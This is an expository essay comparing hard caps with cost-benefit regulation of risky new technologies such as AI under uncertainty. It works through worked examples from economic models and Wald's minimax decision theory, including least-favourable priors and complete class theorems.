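# Hard caps versus cost-benefit regulation of transformative technologies under uncertainty

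## The regulator's problem

A regulator who oversees a new technology usually has to set rules before anyone knows whether it will do more good than harm. A cost-benefit regulator assigns probabilities to everything uncertain and chooses the rule with the highest expected payoff for society. A worst-case regulator finds the lowest expected payoff each rule could yield across all the possibilities under consideration, and chooses the rule for which that figure is highest. Worst-case reasoning can lead to a hard cap, which is a level of the technology that a firm may not exceed however much it is willing to pay. A cost-benefit regulator may also choose a cap if its expected payoff is highest. The dispute is over whether uncertainty alone justifies one.

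US federal agencies have had to assess the costs and benefits of their major rules since 1993. The White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB) oversees this work and tells agencies how to do it. OMB (2023) wrote that careful analysis can "increase net benefits for society as a whole". It rewrote its guidance that year, then went back to the 2003 version in early 2025. *Ensuring Durability and Objectivity in Regulatory Analysis* (2025) discusses this reversal.

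New technologies make cost-benefit analysis difficult. *Adaptive Regulation of Emerging Technologies, Risks and Reactions* (2026) describes an emerging technology as a bundle of opportunities and risks that people know little about at first, and whose harms or benefits may be extreme. Regulation is a similar bundle, because a rule that reduces one risk can create others.

*Robust Technology Regulation*, by the MIT economists Koh and Sanguanmoo (2024), models this situation using a few stylised facts. Nobody knows at the start whether the technology is beneficial or harmful. The firm developing it has different interests from wider society. Both the firm and the regulator learn about the technology as development goes on, but the firm learns more.

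### The technology and its developer

The technology level, written l, measures how far development or deployment has gone. For an experimental drug, l might be the number of people who have taken it. The level starts at zero and cannot exceed a maximum, L. The state is whether the technology is beneficial or harmful. Every rise in the level makes society better off in the beneficial state and worse off in the harmful one. Using only two states is a simplification, but Koh and Sanguanmoo report that nearly all their results hold for any number of states ranked from worse to better.

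The level can rise but not fall. People who have learned how to build a bomb or a synthetic pathogen cannot unlearn it, and a company that has released the weights of an AI model (the numbers that determine its behaviour) cannot recall the copies. *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) gives a more everyday example: secondary schools that have adopted large language models such as ChatGPT may be unable to remove them, even after it becomes clear that they harm learning. In the paper's model, if disaster strikes while an industry is using the technology, there is only some probability that the industry cannot stop using it. That is probably more realistic for most technologies than complete irreversibility. Assuming complete irreversibility favours caution because it makes every overshoot permanent.

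A belief is the probability that someone assigns to the beneficial state, given what she has seen so far. Her starting belief is called the prior, and Koh and Sanguanmoo assume that the regulator and developer share it. Both then update by Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in light of evidence. Under that rule nobody can expect, on average, to become more optimistic, so if a test will probably raise someone's belief, the less likely result must lower it by more. Suppose the prior is one half, a test without an accident would raise the developer's belief to two thirds, and an accident would prove the technology harmful and lower it to zero. The chance of an accident must then be one in four, because three quarters of two thirds is one half.

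*Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) distinguishes learning by doing, where scaling up a technology reveals its effects, from learning by waiting, where information arrives with time alone. Learning by doing can take a dangerous technology past the point where it can be reversed, while learning by waiting delays any benefits. The earlier model has only learning by doing, so a developer who stops raising the technology's level also stops learning.

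In both models the developer sees everything the regulator sees and possibly more. It may run private tests or get the same results sooner. A learning process is a full description of what information arrives, and when, as the level rises. Only the developer knows which learning process it faces.

The developer's better information is a concern because its interests often differ from society's. One reason is externalities, which are costs or benefits that fall on people other than the decision-maker. Acemoglu and Lensman give the example of disinformation on social media, which may be disastrous for democracy and profitable for the platforms. Limited liability, which restricts what a firm must pay for the damage it does, has a similar effect. A firm may also bear its full share of the harm and still push the technology too far because it stands to gain far more than anyone else. Competition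 can make things worse. Koh and Sanguanmoo model a race in which a disaster hurts every firm equally but each firm keeps its own gains, and show that all the firms go as far as the one with the most to gain would go alone.

In all these cases, at any given belief and with nothing further to learn, the developer wants a level at least as high as society does. Koh and Sanguanmoo assume this in their model, which rules out an over-cautious firm that fears a lawsuit more than society fears the harm. A cap would not correct that over-caution.

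### A running example

In a simple example of the conflict, society gains l if the technology is beneficial and loses l² if it is harmful, and each has a prior probability of one half. The developer takes the whole gain but counts only a share k = 1/2 of the harm.

| | Payoff if beneficial | Payoff if harmful |
|---|---|---|
| Society | l | −l² |
| Developer | l | −l²/2 |

These payoffs are illustrative, and are useful mainly because they keep the arithmetic easy. They are not measurements or estimates for any technology. Their one substantive assumption is that doubling the level doubles the possible gain but quadruples the possible harm.

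Take the regulator first, and suppose that nobody will learn anything. With even odds, society's expected payoff from level l is

l/2 − l²/2.

Raising the level l adds expected gain at a rate of 1/2 and expected harm at a rate of l. The regulator wants to stop at l = 0.5, where the two rates are equal. Society's expected payoff there is 0.25 − 0.125 = 0.125.

The developer does the same sum with half the harm left out, so its expected payoff is

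l/2 − l²/4.

An unregulated developer counts further harm at a rate of only l/2, which does not match the rate of gain until level 1, so it develops the technology to that level. There the developer expects a net benefit of 0.25 for itself, while society expects 0.5 − 0.5 = 0. Society would have expected a net benefit from the technology at a lower level.

The same pattern holds when the odds are not even. At a belief μ, society wants the level μ/(2(1 − μ)) and the developer wants twice that, μ/(1 − μ). As long as the developer's level does not exceed the maximum L, society's expected payoff there is zero. The pattern does change with k, the share of the harm the developer counts. At even odds, a developer who counts three quarters of the harm stops at about 0.67, where society's expected payoff is 0.111, close to the best possible 0.125. One who counts only a quarter goes to level 2, where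 society's expected payoff is −1.

### Taxes and caps

A regulator who knows all this has two obvious remedies. One is a Pigouvian tax, which rises with the level so that the developer pays for some of the harm it ignores. In the example, a charge of 0.25 per unit cuts the developer's rate of gain from 0.5 to 0.25, so the developer chooses to stop at 0.5. The other remedy is a hard cap at 0.5, with no charge below it. Koh and Sanguanmoo treat both as taxes, since a cap is equivalent to a tax that is zero up to the limit and infinite beyond it. They leave the revenue out of society's payoff because the government can return it, and they also count burdens such as slow and costly approvals as taxes.

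If the regulator knows the developer's preferences and knows that the developer will learn nothing, the tax and the cap both produce level 0.5 and an expected payoff of 0.125. The outcomes differ if she is wrong about either the developer's preferences or whether it will learn. Suppose that the highest possible level is 2, and that she has fixed the tax at 0.25 per unit or the cap at 0.5.

| What turns out to be true | Society's expected payoff under the tax | Under the cap |
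|---|---|---|
| Developer learns nothing, k = 1/2 | 0.125 | 0.125 |
| Developer learns nothing, k = 1/4 | 0 | 0.125 |
| Developer learns the state at once, k = 1/2 | 1 | 0.25 |

In the second row, the developer cares less about the harm than the regulator supposed. The tax is now too weak, so the developer goes on to level 1, while the cap holds it at 0.5 however little it cares. In the third row, the developer learns before it starts whether the technology is safe. If the technology is harmful, the developer stays at zero under either rule. If it is beneficial, the developer under the tax pays and goes all the way to 2, while the developer under the cap has to stop at 0.5 despite knowing that the technology is good. The cap never yields less than 0.125 in these rows, and Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that this minimum holds for every learning process their model allows, but guaranteeing it can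 mean giving up much of the benefit of a good technology.

### Risk and ambiguity

If the regulator could say how likely each row is, she could average the outcomes in each column and pick the better column. Economists have long asked whether she can. Knight (1921), in *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit*, used "risk" for cases where people know how outcomes are distributed in a group of similar instances, either by calculation or from past records, as an insurer does. He used "uncertainty" for cases where no such group exists, usually because the situation is close to unique.

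Economists now often call uncertainty with unknown probabilities "ambiguity", the term used in Ellsberg (1961), *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms*. His best-known example is an urn of 90 balls, of which thirty are red and the other sixty are black or yellow in unknown proportions. Given the choice between winning $100 if a red ball is drawn and winning it if a black ball is drawn, many people pick red. Given the choice between "black or yellow" and "red or yellow", many of the same people pick "black or yellow". No probability for black fits both choices, because the first makes sense only if they think black is less likely than red, and the second only if they think it is more likely. People who choose this way prefer bets whose odds they know, and Ellsberg regarded their behaviour as deliberate and orderly.

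Ambiguity, then, is uncertainty for which the decision-maker has no single probability distribution she is willing to use. It does not follow that she should reason from the worst case. Knight thought his distinction between risk and uncertainty made no difference to conduct in a single instance, because a person turns her opinion into a probability and treats it like any other. A transformative technology is a clear example of a single instance, so on Knight's account the regulator might as well use her best guess in the cost-benefit calculation. Ellsberg's urn is good evidence that reasonable people do not always behave this way, but weaker evidence about how a public authority ought to behave.

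Koh and Sanguanmoo's regulator has an ordinary prior over the state, but she has no probability for the developer's learning process or, in the more demanding version of the problem, for its preferences. She therefore averages over whether the technology is beneficial or harmful, and takes the worst case only over what the developer might learn and want. If she also took the worst case over the state, the problem would be nearly trivial. In the running example, any level l above zero loses l² if the technology is harmful, so a ban would give the best guarantee.

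This division is convenient, but it may not match the real uncertainty. Koh and Sanguanmoo cite forecasts of the tail risks from artificial intelligence in which the 25th and 75th percentiles differ by a factor of about 100. That disagreement is about the state, for which their model has one agreed number. They also mention a dispute among computer scientists over how much testing can reveal about the safety of AI systems, which suits their purpose better because it is about the learning process.

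The last two rows of the table show that the choice between the tax and the cap can depend on how the regulator handles uncertainty. Suppose she is sure that one of the two rows describes the actual case. If she is willing to assign a probability to the developer being well informed, she should pick the tax when that probability exceeds one in seven. If she is unwilling and compares guaranteed minimums instead, she picks the cap, because it yields at least 0.125 and the tax might yield nothing. She then gives up 0.75 if the developer turns out to have known the truth all along. Does uncertainty about what the developer will learn justify a cap?

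## Cost-benefit regulation when learning can be predicted

The cost-benefit regulator in the running example fixed a tax or a cap at the start and took no account of what she might learn later. She can do better if she can predict how information will arrive, even without knowing what it will show, because she can then plan around it. The plan with the highest expected payoff often begins with a delay or a limit.

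### The value of waiting

Arrow and Fisher worked out the basic argument in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974), and Henry reached a similar result the same year in *Investment Decisions under Uncertainty*. Fisher restates it in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics* (1997), using the example of a tract of land that an authority can preserve or develop in each of two periods. Development is permanent. Nobody knows at first whether the land will be worth more developed or preserved, but everyone will know by the start of the second period.

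Suppose that developed land yields a benefit of 1 in the first period and either 4 or −3 in the second, with equal probability. Preserved land yields nothing. An analyst who replaces the uncertain second-period benefit with its average, 0.5, will develop at once and expect a total of 1.5. Waiting one period is better, because the authority can then develop the land if it learns that the benefit will be 4 and preserve it if it learns that the benefit will be −3, for an average of 2.

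Option value is what the decision-maker gains by being able to respond to news:

option value = E[max(developed, preserved)] − max(E[developed], E[preserved]).

E is the average over the possible states, and the two terms inside the brackets are second-period benefits. In the example, the option value is 2 − 0.5 = 1.5. The option value is never negative, because someone who chooses after hearing the news can always make the choice she would have made before. It does not depend on risk aversion. Fisher admits that generations of cost-benefit analysts, including himself, had used the averages and so left this value out.

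Option value does not always justify waiting. If developing the land at once brought 2 in the first period, the total would be 2.5 and the authority should go ahead. Still, Arrow and Fisher concluded that an efficient policy will generally involve "some restriction of the activity". The OECD explains how to include the value of waiting in the standard cost-benefit rule. Arrow and Fisher's result is less secure when the authority chooses how much to develop and not just whether to. According to *The Irreversibility Effect Revisited*, the result holds more widely than economists had recognised, but fails if people are very unwilling to shift consumption from one period to another.

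### A disaster that may never come

Acemoglu and Lensman apply this reasoning to a technology that can spread through a whole economy. In their model, each of many sectors uses either an old technology or a new one whose quality grows faster. The new technology may be able to cause a disaster. If it can, the disaster arrives at a random time and begins to damage every sector using the technology. Sectors that can return to the old technology do so, and the damage continues in the rest.

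Let p be the probability that a disaster is coming, and λ the rate at which it arrives if it is. As long as no disaster occurs, p falls at the rate λp(1 − p), by Bayes' rule. With a starting p of 20% and λ = 0.05 (an average wait of 20 years if the disaster is coming), p falls to about 8% after 20 quiet years and about 3% after 40. The regulator learns this just by waiting, and learns as much when one sector uses the technology as when all of them do.

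A sector should adopt the new technology when its extra output today exceeds the expected cost of being unable to give it up:

Q_N − Q_O > pλη × [Q_O/(ρ − g_O) + (D − 1)Q_N/(ρ − g_N)].

Q_N and Q_O are the output of the new and old technologies, g_N and g_O are their growth rates, and ρ is society's discount rate. The damage is D times the sector's new output, and η is the probability that the sector cannot switch back. The term in brackets is the discounted value of the old output the sector would lose, plus the amount by which future damage exceeds future output. Sectors with low D pass this test first, so adoption is gradual.

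In one example, Acemoglu and Lensman let D range evenly from 1 to 5, set η at one half and ρ at 4%, and have the old technology grow at 2% a year. They start p at 20% because a survey of AI experts had put existential risk at about 10% and they wanted to include lesser misuses. The two technologies start out equally good. With these values, the condition above gives the following shares of sectors that should be using the new technology if no disaster has occurred.

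| Years without a disaster | New technology grows 2.6% a year | New technology grows 3.8% a year |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 3% | 5% |
| 30 | 29% | 14% |
| 40 | 78% | 30% |
| 50 | 100% | 58% |
| 60 | 100% | 100% |

Adoption is convex, meaning it starts slowly and then accelerates. Expected damage is the probability of damage, p, times its size, D, so each time p halves, the regulator can tolerate roughly twice the damage, and many more sectors qualify. This pattern depends on how the sectors differ. If they all face the same damage but differ in how useful the technology is to them, learning tends to make adoption slow down.

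The very long delays result largely from the assumption that the new technology starts out no better than the old, so waiting loses almost no benefit in the early years. If the slower-growing technology began 50% better, 12% of sectors would adopt it immediately under the same condition, and 58% after 20 years. There would still be a case for starting gradually, but the case for waiting decades looks weaker.

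### Why faster growth can call for slower adoption

In the table, the faster-growing technology is adopted more slowly except in the earliest years. Acemoglu and Lensman give two reasons. Damage is proportional to the technology's quality, so the potential damage from a disaster rises more quickly when the technology grows faster. Faster growth also gives the distant future more weight relative to the next few years, which makes a short delay less harmful compared with a permanent mistake. As the growth rate approaches the discount rate, the best level of adoption falls to zero.

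These conclusions depend on damage growing with capability. When Acemoglu and Lensman hold the damage fixed, faster growth calls for faster adoption. They think proportional damage suits AI better, since a more capable system can do more harm in the wrong hands. That is plausible for disinformation or cyberattacks, but less clear for harms with a natural limit, such as the loss of a particular kind of job.

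### Taxes and temporary bans

Private firms adopt too early because they bear only part of the damage. Suppose a sector's social damage is 4 times its output, but the firm bears only 2 times its output. The firm then adopts the slower-growing technology in the table after about 29 years, while the socially optimal wait is about 40 years.

A tax can correct this exactly if the regulator can set a different one for each sector. The right tax on using the technology equals the expected discounted damage that the firm ignores. This tax falls as p falls and rises as the technology improves.

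A uniform tax is less effective because it delays every sector without changing the order in which they adopt. The firms that bear the least damage themselves still adopt first, and they may be the ones that harm society most. Acemoglu and Lensman therefore consider a regulatory sandbox, which bars only sectors above a chosen level of social damage from using the technology until a set date. They prove that some sandbox is better than no regulation whenever firms ignore part of the damage. Combining a sandbox with a uniform tax generally works better than either alone, because the ban changes the order of adoption and the tax adjusts its timing.

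The sandbox sets a temporary hard cap of zero in the sectors it covers. The regulator imposes it to maximise expected welfare, without considering the worst case. She limits quantities because she cannot set a separate price for each sector. In Weitzman's well-known comparison of prices and quantities, the choice between them depends instead on uncertainty about costs and benefits.

### How much risk growth is worth

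Acemoglu and Lensman value every unit of output equally, however rich people are when they receive it. Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, drops that assumption and finds that doing so matters a great deal. He supposes that AI raises consumption by 10% a year but carries a 1% risk of human extinction for each year society uses it. Society chooses only how long to use it.

Society should stop when another year's growth is no longer worth the risk to people's lives. Jones values a year of life in the United States at about $250,000, or about six times a year's consumption. A 1% risk is worth accepting for 10% growth until a year of life is worth ten times a year's consumption. How soon that happens depends on how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people become richer, which economists call the curvature of utility.

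With logarithmic utility, each doubling of consumption adds the same amount to well-being. The multiple then rises so slowly that society should run the AI for 40 years, become 55 times richer, and accept a one in three chance of extinction. If the coefficient of relative risk aversion is 2, rather than 1 as in logarithmic utility, well-being has a ceiling, and society should stop after four and a half years, with consumption up 57% and a total risk of 4%. If the annual risk is 2%, society should not run the AI at all in either case.

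Jones says he made up the 1% and 2% figures to illustrate the trade-off. The sensitivity to curvature is the more robust result. In a second version of the model, AI poses a single, immediate risk of extinction, and with the higher curvature even infinite consumption justifies a risk of only about 7%. Longer lives raise the acceptable risk much more than higher consumption does. If AI delivers 10% growth and also halves the death rate, the acceptable risk rises from about 5% to 29%, because extra years of life do not lose value the way extra consumption does.

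Two cost-benefit regulators could therefore agree on every probability and still disagree about whether to stop the technology. Jones also treats a 10% chance of extinction as equivalent to the certain death of 10% of the population. He notes that many people think extinction is worse, a view that would lower the acceptable risk.

### Learning from use

The case for delay is strongest if information arrives while society waits. Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, models a technology whose harms people can discover only by using it. A regulator chooses an adoption rate between 0 and 1 in each of two periods. If the technology is harmful, the chance of finding out in the first period equals that period's adoption rate.

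Suppose that full adoption brings a benefit of 1 per period, that a harmful technology also does damage of 3 per period, and that both periods count equally. Without learning, the regulator should adopt only if the probability of harm is below one third. At 40%, full adoption in the first period has an expected payoff of 1 − 1.2 = −0.2, but it also reveals whether the technology is harmful. If adoption is reversible, she can then withdraw a harmful technology and keep a safe one, which adds 0.6 on average and brings the expected total to 0.4. Full adoption in the first period remains worthwhile up to a 50% probability of harm, so the prospect of learning is a reason to speed up here.

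The choice is harder when adoption is irreversible, because widespread use is more likely to reveal a harm but also leaves society with more of that harm. The table shows the best first-period adoption rate when the regulator cannot lower it later. In the last column, laboratory work has a 50% chance of detecting a harmful technology, whether or not anyone is using it.

| Probability of harm | No learning | Learning from use | Learning in the laboratory |
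|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 1 | 0.58 | 0 |
| 35% | 0 | 0.46 | 0 |

The middle column stays near one half because that first-period rate minimizes expected use of a harmful technology in the second period. If the technology is harmful and the first-period rate is x, the regulator finds out with probability x and keeps the rate at x. Otherwise she sees nothing wrong and raises it to 1. Expected second-period use is therefore x² + (1 − x), which is lowest at x = 1/2. Learning from use makes the regulator more cautious than she would be without it when the probability of harm is 30%, but less cautious when it is 35%, because the expected benefit of a partial trial then outweighs its expected harm.

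Both kinds of learning exist, and Gans suggests where each works best. Laboratory tests suit drugs, building materials and other products whose effects carry over to ordinary use. They are less informative about technologies that change how people behave. A classroom test of generative AI may show that students become less motivated, but it will probably miss new ways of learning that take years to develop. Acemoglu and Lensman defend their assumption by arguing that people can gradually recognise many misuses before a technology has spread everywhere, though they accept that early adoption might speed up learning or add to the danger.

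### Liability after the event

A regulator who expects to learn about harms later might also wait until then to charge firms for them. *Regulating the Direction of Innovation* (Gans, 2024) compares bans on a harmful technology, bans on research into it, taxes, and liability, which makes firms pay for harm after it happens. In the paper's model, researchers choose which of two competing technologies to improve.

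Suppose each improvement to a harmful technology adds 1 to its value, and using the technology does 1.5 of damage. The technology is therefore not worth using until its second version, which is worth 2. A ban on adoption removes the incentive to develop that version. A tax of 1.5 keeps the first version out of use but still rewards anyone who produces the second. Gans finds that the tax does at least as well as the ban, and that banning research while allowing adoption is the worst policy.

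Liability does at least as well as the tax in this model, mainly because Gans lets the regulator tax only proven harms. A firm liable for any harm it causes also considers harms that are possible but unproven. If the regulator could tax those expected harms too, a tax could achieve the best outcome by itself, at least under one common assumption about how research effort produces results.

Liability would have a further advantage if the firm knew more than the regulator. In the running example, a developer that paid for all the harm would have the same payoffs as society. It would therefore use everything it knew to choose the level society wants, and the regulator would not need that information.

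Damages can be hard to collect. A firm whose technology is worth 1 cannot pay for damage of 1.5 out of what the technology earns, so it still ignores part of the harm. The shortfall is greatest for the largest disasters, and an extinction would leave no one to pay or collect damages. Gans calls liability a relatively optimistic assumption in practice and accepts that bans are easier to impose. He also finds that the case for a ban is stronger when no feasible improvement could outweigh the harm. Liability is therefore a good substitute for limits set in advance when harms are moderate and firms can pay for them.

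### What the regulator has to know

Predicting how information will arrive is much harder than these examples make it look. Acemoglu and Lensman's regulator needs to know λ to set her tax or choose when to end the ban, but they acknowledge huge uncertainty about their parameters. In Gans's model of adoption, the regulator needs to know whether harms are discovered in use or in the laboratory.

A mistake about how harm can be detected can lower the regulator's expected payoff. For the irreversible technology with a 35% probability of harm, a regulator who believes that only use reveals harm will set adoption at 0.46. If only the laboratory can detect the harm, her expected payoff is 0.11, whereas waiting would have given her 0.30. The opposite mistake leads to an expected loss rather than a smaller gain. A regulator who wrongly trusts the laboratory will wait, see no evidence of harm, take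 this as reassurance and adopt the technology in full. She then loses 0.05 on average, whereas a partial trial would have given her an expected payoff of 0.10.

The firms in these models also have no private information about the harm. In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, firms always hold the same belief p as the regulator, so the regulator can predict when each firm will adopt and set a tax that changes that date. If a developer has its own test results, the regulator cannot predict how it will respond to a tax.

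The regulator could still do a cost-benefit calculation if she had a probability for each possible learning process. A sufficiently diffuse prior or a heavy enough tail of extreme harms might even lead her to choose a cap. Without those probabilities, she needs another way to choose between a tax and a cap.

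## Minimax rules and least-favourable priors

Wald's *Statistical Decision Functions* (1950) sets out a general theory of how to choose a rule when nobody has probabilities for the facts that determine its results. One of its examples is a buyer who must accept or reject a large batch of goods without knowing what proportion is defective. Testing every item would cost too much, so the buyer needs a rule that fixes how many items to test and what to do after each possible result. A regulator's tax or cap is a rule in the same sense, because the regulator sets it before knowing what the developer will learn or want.

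### Comparing rules without probabilities

Let θ stand for the unknown facts and δ for a rule. The risk function R(θ, δ) is the expected loss from using rule δ when the facts are θ, including the cost of gathering evidence. The expectation averages over the evidence that might turn up but not over θ, so each rule has a separate risk for every possible θ. A loss is a payoff with the sign reversed, so a low maximum risk means a high guaranteed expected payoff.

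One rule dominates another if its risk is never higher and is sometimes lower. A rule is admissible if no other rule dominates it. Wald gives the example of someone who takes nine normally distributed readings and must decide whether their true mean is above or below zero, where a mistake does no harm if the mean is very close to zero. She could base her decision on the average of the readings or on their median. The average gives a lower risk whenever a mistake would matter, so the median rule is inadmissible.

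Many rules usually pass this test. Hoff (2013), in *Minimax estimation*, considers estimates of a proportion that are a weighted average of the observed proportion and a number chosen beforehand. Every such estimate is admissible, whatever the number, as long as the number's weight is strictly between 0 and 1. Choosing among admissible rules means deciding which values of θ matter most.

Wald studied two ways of choosing a decision rule δ. The cost-benefit regulator uses a Bayes rule, which has the lowest average risk r(π, δ) under a given prior π over the facts. The worst-case regulator uses a minimax rule, which has the lowest maximum risk.

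### A game against nature

Wald treated the decision as a game between an experimenter and an imaginary opponent called nature. The experimenter picks a rule to keep risk low, and nature picks the facts to make it high, without either seeing the other's choice. If nature picks at random, its probabilities form a prior. The least-favourable prior gives the experimenter the highest average risk when she uses the best rule for that prior.

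In a small game of this kind based on the running example, the regulator chooses either the tax of 0.25 per unit or the cap at 0.5, and nature chooses between two developers. One learns nothing and counts a quarter of the harm, while the other learns the truth at once and counts half. Let q be the probability that nature picks the informed developer. Society's expected payoff is q under the tax and 0.125 + 0.125q under the cap. A regulator who knew q would choose the policy with the larger payoff, and that payoff is lowest when q = 0. The least-favourable prior therefore assigns probability 1 to the uninformed developer. The regulator's best response is the cap, which gives society an expected payoff of 0.125.

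The cap and this prior form a saddle point, meaning that neither the regulator nor nature can do better by changing its choice alone. Nature cannot push the payoff below 0.125 if the regulator chooses the cap, and the regulator cannot raise it above 0.125 if nature chooses q = 0.

A saddle point matters because the order of moves can otherwise affect the result. An experimenter who knows nature's prior before choosing can never do worse than one who must choose first:

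max over π of min over δ of r(π, δ) ≤ min over δ of max over θ of R(θ, δ).

John von Neumann proved that the two sides are equal if each player has finitely many options and may randomise. Wald extended this to many infinite games but gave a simple example where the equality fails. Each player names a whole number, and whoever names the larger one wins 1 from the other. A player who knows the opponent's strategy can choose a number that will almost always be larger, so neither player has a safe strategy.

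Wald acknowledged that "we can hardly say that Nature wishes to maximize" the risk, but he thought it perhaps not unreasonable to behave as if it did when we don't know its choice. He added that the game was worth studying even for people who reject that attitude, because it leads to general results about admissible rules.

### Finding a minimax rule

Searching every possible rule for the one with the lowest maximum risk looks hopeless. A short argument makes it manageable. Suppose that δ* is the Bayes rule for a prior π*, and that its risk never exceeds its average risk under that prior:

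R(θ, δ*) ≤ r(π*, δ*) for every θ.

Now take any other rule δ. Its maximum risk is at least as large as its average risk under π*, because no average can exceed the maximum. That average is at least r(π*, δ*), because δ* is the Bayes rule for π*. Putting these together with the assumption gives

max R(θ, δ) ≥ r(π*, δ) ≥ r(π*, δ*) ≥ max R(θ, δ*).

No rule has a lower maximum risk than δ*, so δ* is minimax.

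The prior π* is also least favourable, meaning that no other prior gives the experimenter a higher average risk when she uses the best rule for it. If she kept using δ* under another prior π, her average risk would be at most max R(θ, δ*), which is no more than r(π*, δ*). The best rule for π does at least as well as δ*.

In practice, one guesses which facts are hardest to deal with, finds the Bayes rule for a prior concentrated on them, and checks that the rule does no worse under any other facts. An argument for a cap can take the same form, with a least-favourable learning process in the role of π*. The check is demanding because, as Hoff points out, it succeeds only if the prior puts all its weight on facts where the rule's risk is at its maximum.

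Some problems have no least-favourable prior. If the mean of a normal distribution could be any number, a wider prior always makes the mean slightly harder to estimate, and no prior is the widest. The sample average is still minimax, because the lowest achievable average risk approaches the sample average's constant risk as the prior widens.

### What a guarantee costs

Suppose someone observes X successes in 100 independent trials and wants to estimate the probability of success, θ. The loss is the square of the error. The obvious estimate is the sample proportion, X/100, which has a risk of θ(1 − θ)/100. The risk is highest at θ = 0.5, where it equals 0.0025.

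Hodges and Lehmann (1950), in *Some Problems in Minimax Point Estimation*, found minimax estimates for several problems with squared error. Hoff derives the one for a proportion by trying priors from the beta family. A beta prior with parameters a and b has the same effect on the estimate as a extra successes and b extra failures, so the Bayes estimate is (X + a)/(100 + a + b). Its risk is

[100θ(1 − θ) + (a − (a + b)θ)²] / (100 + a + b)².

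The first term in the brackets comes from chance variation in the trials, and the second from the bias the prior introduces. If a and b are both 5, the terms containing θ cancel, leaving 25 in the brackets. The estimate is then (X + 5)/110, and its risk is 25/110², or about 0.00207, for every θ. Because the risk is constant, its maximum equals its average under the prior, so this estimate is minimax and the beta prior with parameters 5 and 5 is least favourable.

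| True probability | Risk of the sample proportion | Risk of the minimax estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.0025 | 0.00207 |
| 0.3 | 0.0021 | 0.00207 |
| 0.2 | 0.0016 | 0.00207 |
| 0.1 | 0.0009 | 0.00207 |
| 0.01 | 0.0001 | 0.00207 |

The minimax estimate reduces the maximum risk by 17%, but it more than doubles the risk when the true probability is 0.1 and multiplies it by about 21 when it is 0.01. The ten imaginary trials pull every estimate towards one half, so someone who sees 10 successes reports 13.6% instead of 10%.

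The minimax estimate has the lower risk only if θ lies between about 0.29 and 0.71. That range shrinks as the number of trials grows. With 10,000 trials it runs from 0.43 to 0.57, and the minimax estimate's worst-case risk is only 2% lower. The minimax estimate may well be the better choice for the vote share of one of two leading candidates, but it would be a poor one for the rate of a rare side effect, even though the same bound on risk holds.

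The result also depends on the loss function. Hoff considers dividing the squared error by θ(1 − θ), so that an error of a given size counts for more when the true probability is close to 0 or 1. The sample proportion then has a constant risk of 0.01 and is the minimax estimate. Similarly, a regulator who doesn't assign probabilities to harms must still decide how much weight to give each one.

She must also limit the possibilities she considers. If the variance of a normal distribution could be arbitrarily large, every estimate of its mean has infinite maximum risk, so every estimate is minimax and the criterion gives no guidance. Hoff gets an answer by assuming an upper limit on the variance or by measuring errors relative to the variance.

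A minimax rule may be inadmissible, meaning that another rule never has higher risk and sometimes has lower risk. For example, when three or more normal means are estimated together under total squared error, the sample averages are minimax, but other estimators have the same maximum risk and lower risk elsewhere. A unique minimax rule is always admissible, because any rule that dominated it would also be minimax. A regulator who finds a minimax rule should therefore check whether another rule offers the same guarantee and has lower risk in some cases.

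### Complete class theorems

The complete class theorems suggest that a regulator cannot easily avoid committing to a prior by choosing a minimax rule. Wald (1947), in *An Essentially Complete Class of Admissible Decision Functions*, proved that, under weak conditions, the Bayes rules for all possible priors form an essentially complete class, meaning that for any rule outside the class, some rule inside it does at least as well whatever the facts are.

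*Aggregation of Pareto optimal models* (2021) sketches the geometry behind the theorem. Suppose there are only two states, and plot each rule as a point whose coordinates are its risks in the two states. The experimenter can reach any point on the line between two rules by randomising between them, so the available points form a convex region. The admissible rules lie along its lower-left edge, because from anywhere else one could reduce one risk without raising the other. At any point on that edge, one can draw a straight line that touches the region without cutting into it. The slope of the line gives a weight for each state, and these weights are a prior under which the rule at that point has the lowest average risk.

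With infinitely many states, the proof needs further conditions. According to *On Extended Admissible Procedures and their Nonstandard Bayes Risk* (2016), Wald's early results required a compact set of possible parameters and a strong form of continuity. The statistician Lucien Le Cam generalised the theory in 1955. *Towards Machine Wald* (2015) describes how he allowed unbounded or even infinite losses and dropped the requirement that the set of decisions be compact. In the version of the theorem in *Bayes with No Shame* (2026), every admissible rule is either a Bayes rule for some prior or a limit of Bayes rules.

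So if a regulator picks an admissible cap, some cost-benefit regulator would also pick it, or come arbitrarily close to doing so. But the second regulator's prior need not be believable, because the theorem starts with the rule and works back to a prior. For example, someone who always estimates θ as 0.3, ignoring all 100 trials, is using a Bayes rule for a prior that makes 0.3 certain. This rule is even admissible, because no other rule has zero risk when θ is 0.3.

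The least-favourable prior in the estimation example is hard to believe too. It puts the probability that θ is below 0.1 at less than one in a thousand, which would be absurd for most side effects. It also changes with the size of the experiment. Its standard deviation is about 0.15 for 100 trials but 0.05 for 10,000, although planning a larger study is no reason to be surer that θ is near one half. *When is the statistical evidence strong enough?* (Epanomeritakis and Viviano, 2026) reports the same behaviour under minimax regret, a related criterion, where the least-favourable distribution shifts with the cost of further evidence.

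A rule can, however, be the best choice under several priors, and some may be easier to defend than the least favourable one. In the game between the tax and the cap, the cap remains the better choice for q up to the one-in-seven threshold found earlier. A cost-benefit regulator could therefore support the cap without being certain that the developer will learn nothing. She would still have to argue that q is that low, and the complete class theorem does not help establish this.

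The theorem does not make every Bayes rule a good one either. If a prior gives a possibility zero probability, its Bayes rule can do needlessly badly when that possibility turns out to be true. According to *Bayes with No Shame*, the remedy in problems with finitely many states is to give every state a positive probability, because any Bayes rule with finite average risk is then admissible.

Neither Wald nor Le Cam took these results as proof that people should reason from a prior. Wald thought that in many problems one could not assume a prior existed, and said he discussed Bayes rules mainly because he needed them for his theorems. In *A Note on Metastatistics*, Le Cam called Leonard Savage's theory, which based decisions on personal probabilities, "too naive for many purposes".

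### Axioms for the maxmin rule

Wald said little in defence of minimax rules beyond calling them a generally reasonable solution when a prior does not exist or is unknown. Gilboa and Schmeidler gave them a separate foundation in *Maxmin Expected Utility with a Non-Unique Prior* (1986; journal version 1989). They asked what conditions on a person's preferences would make her a maxmin decision-maker.

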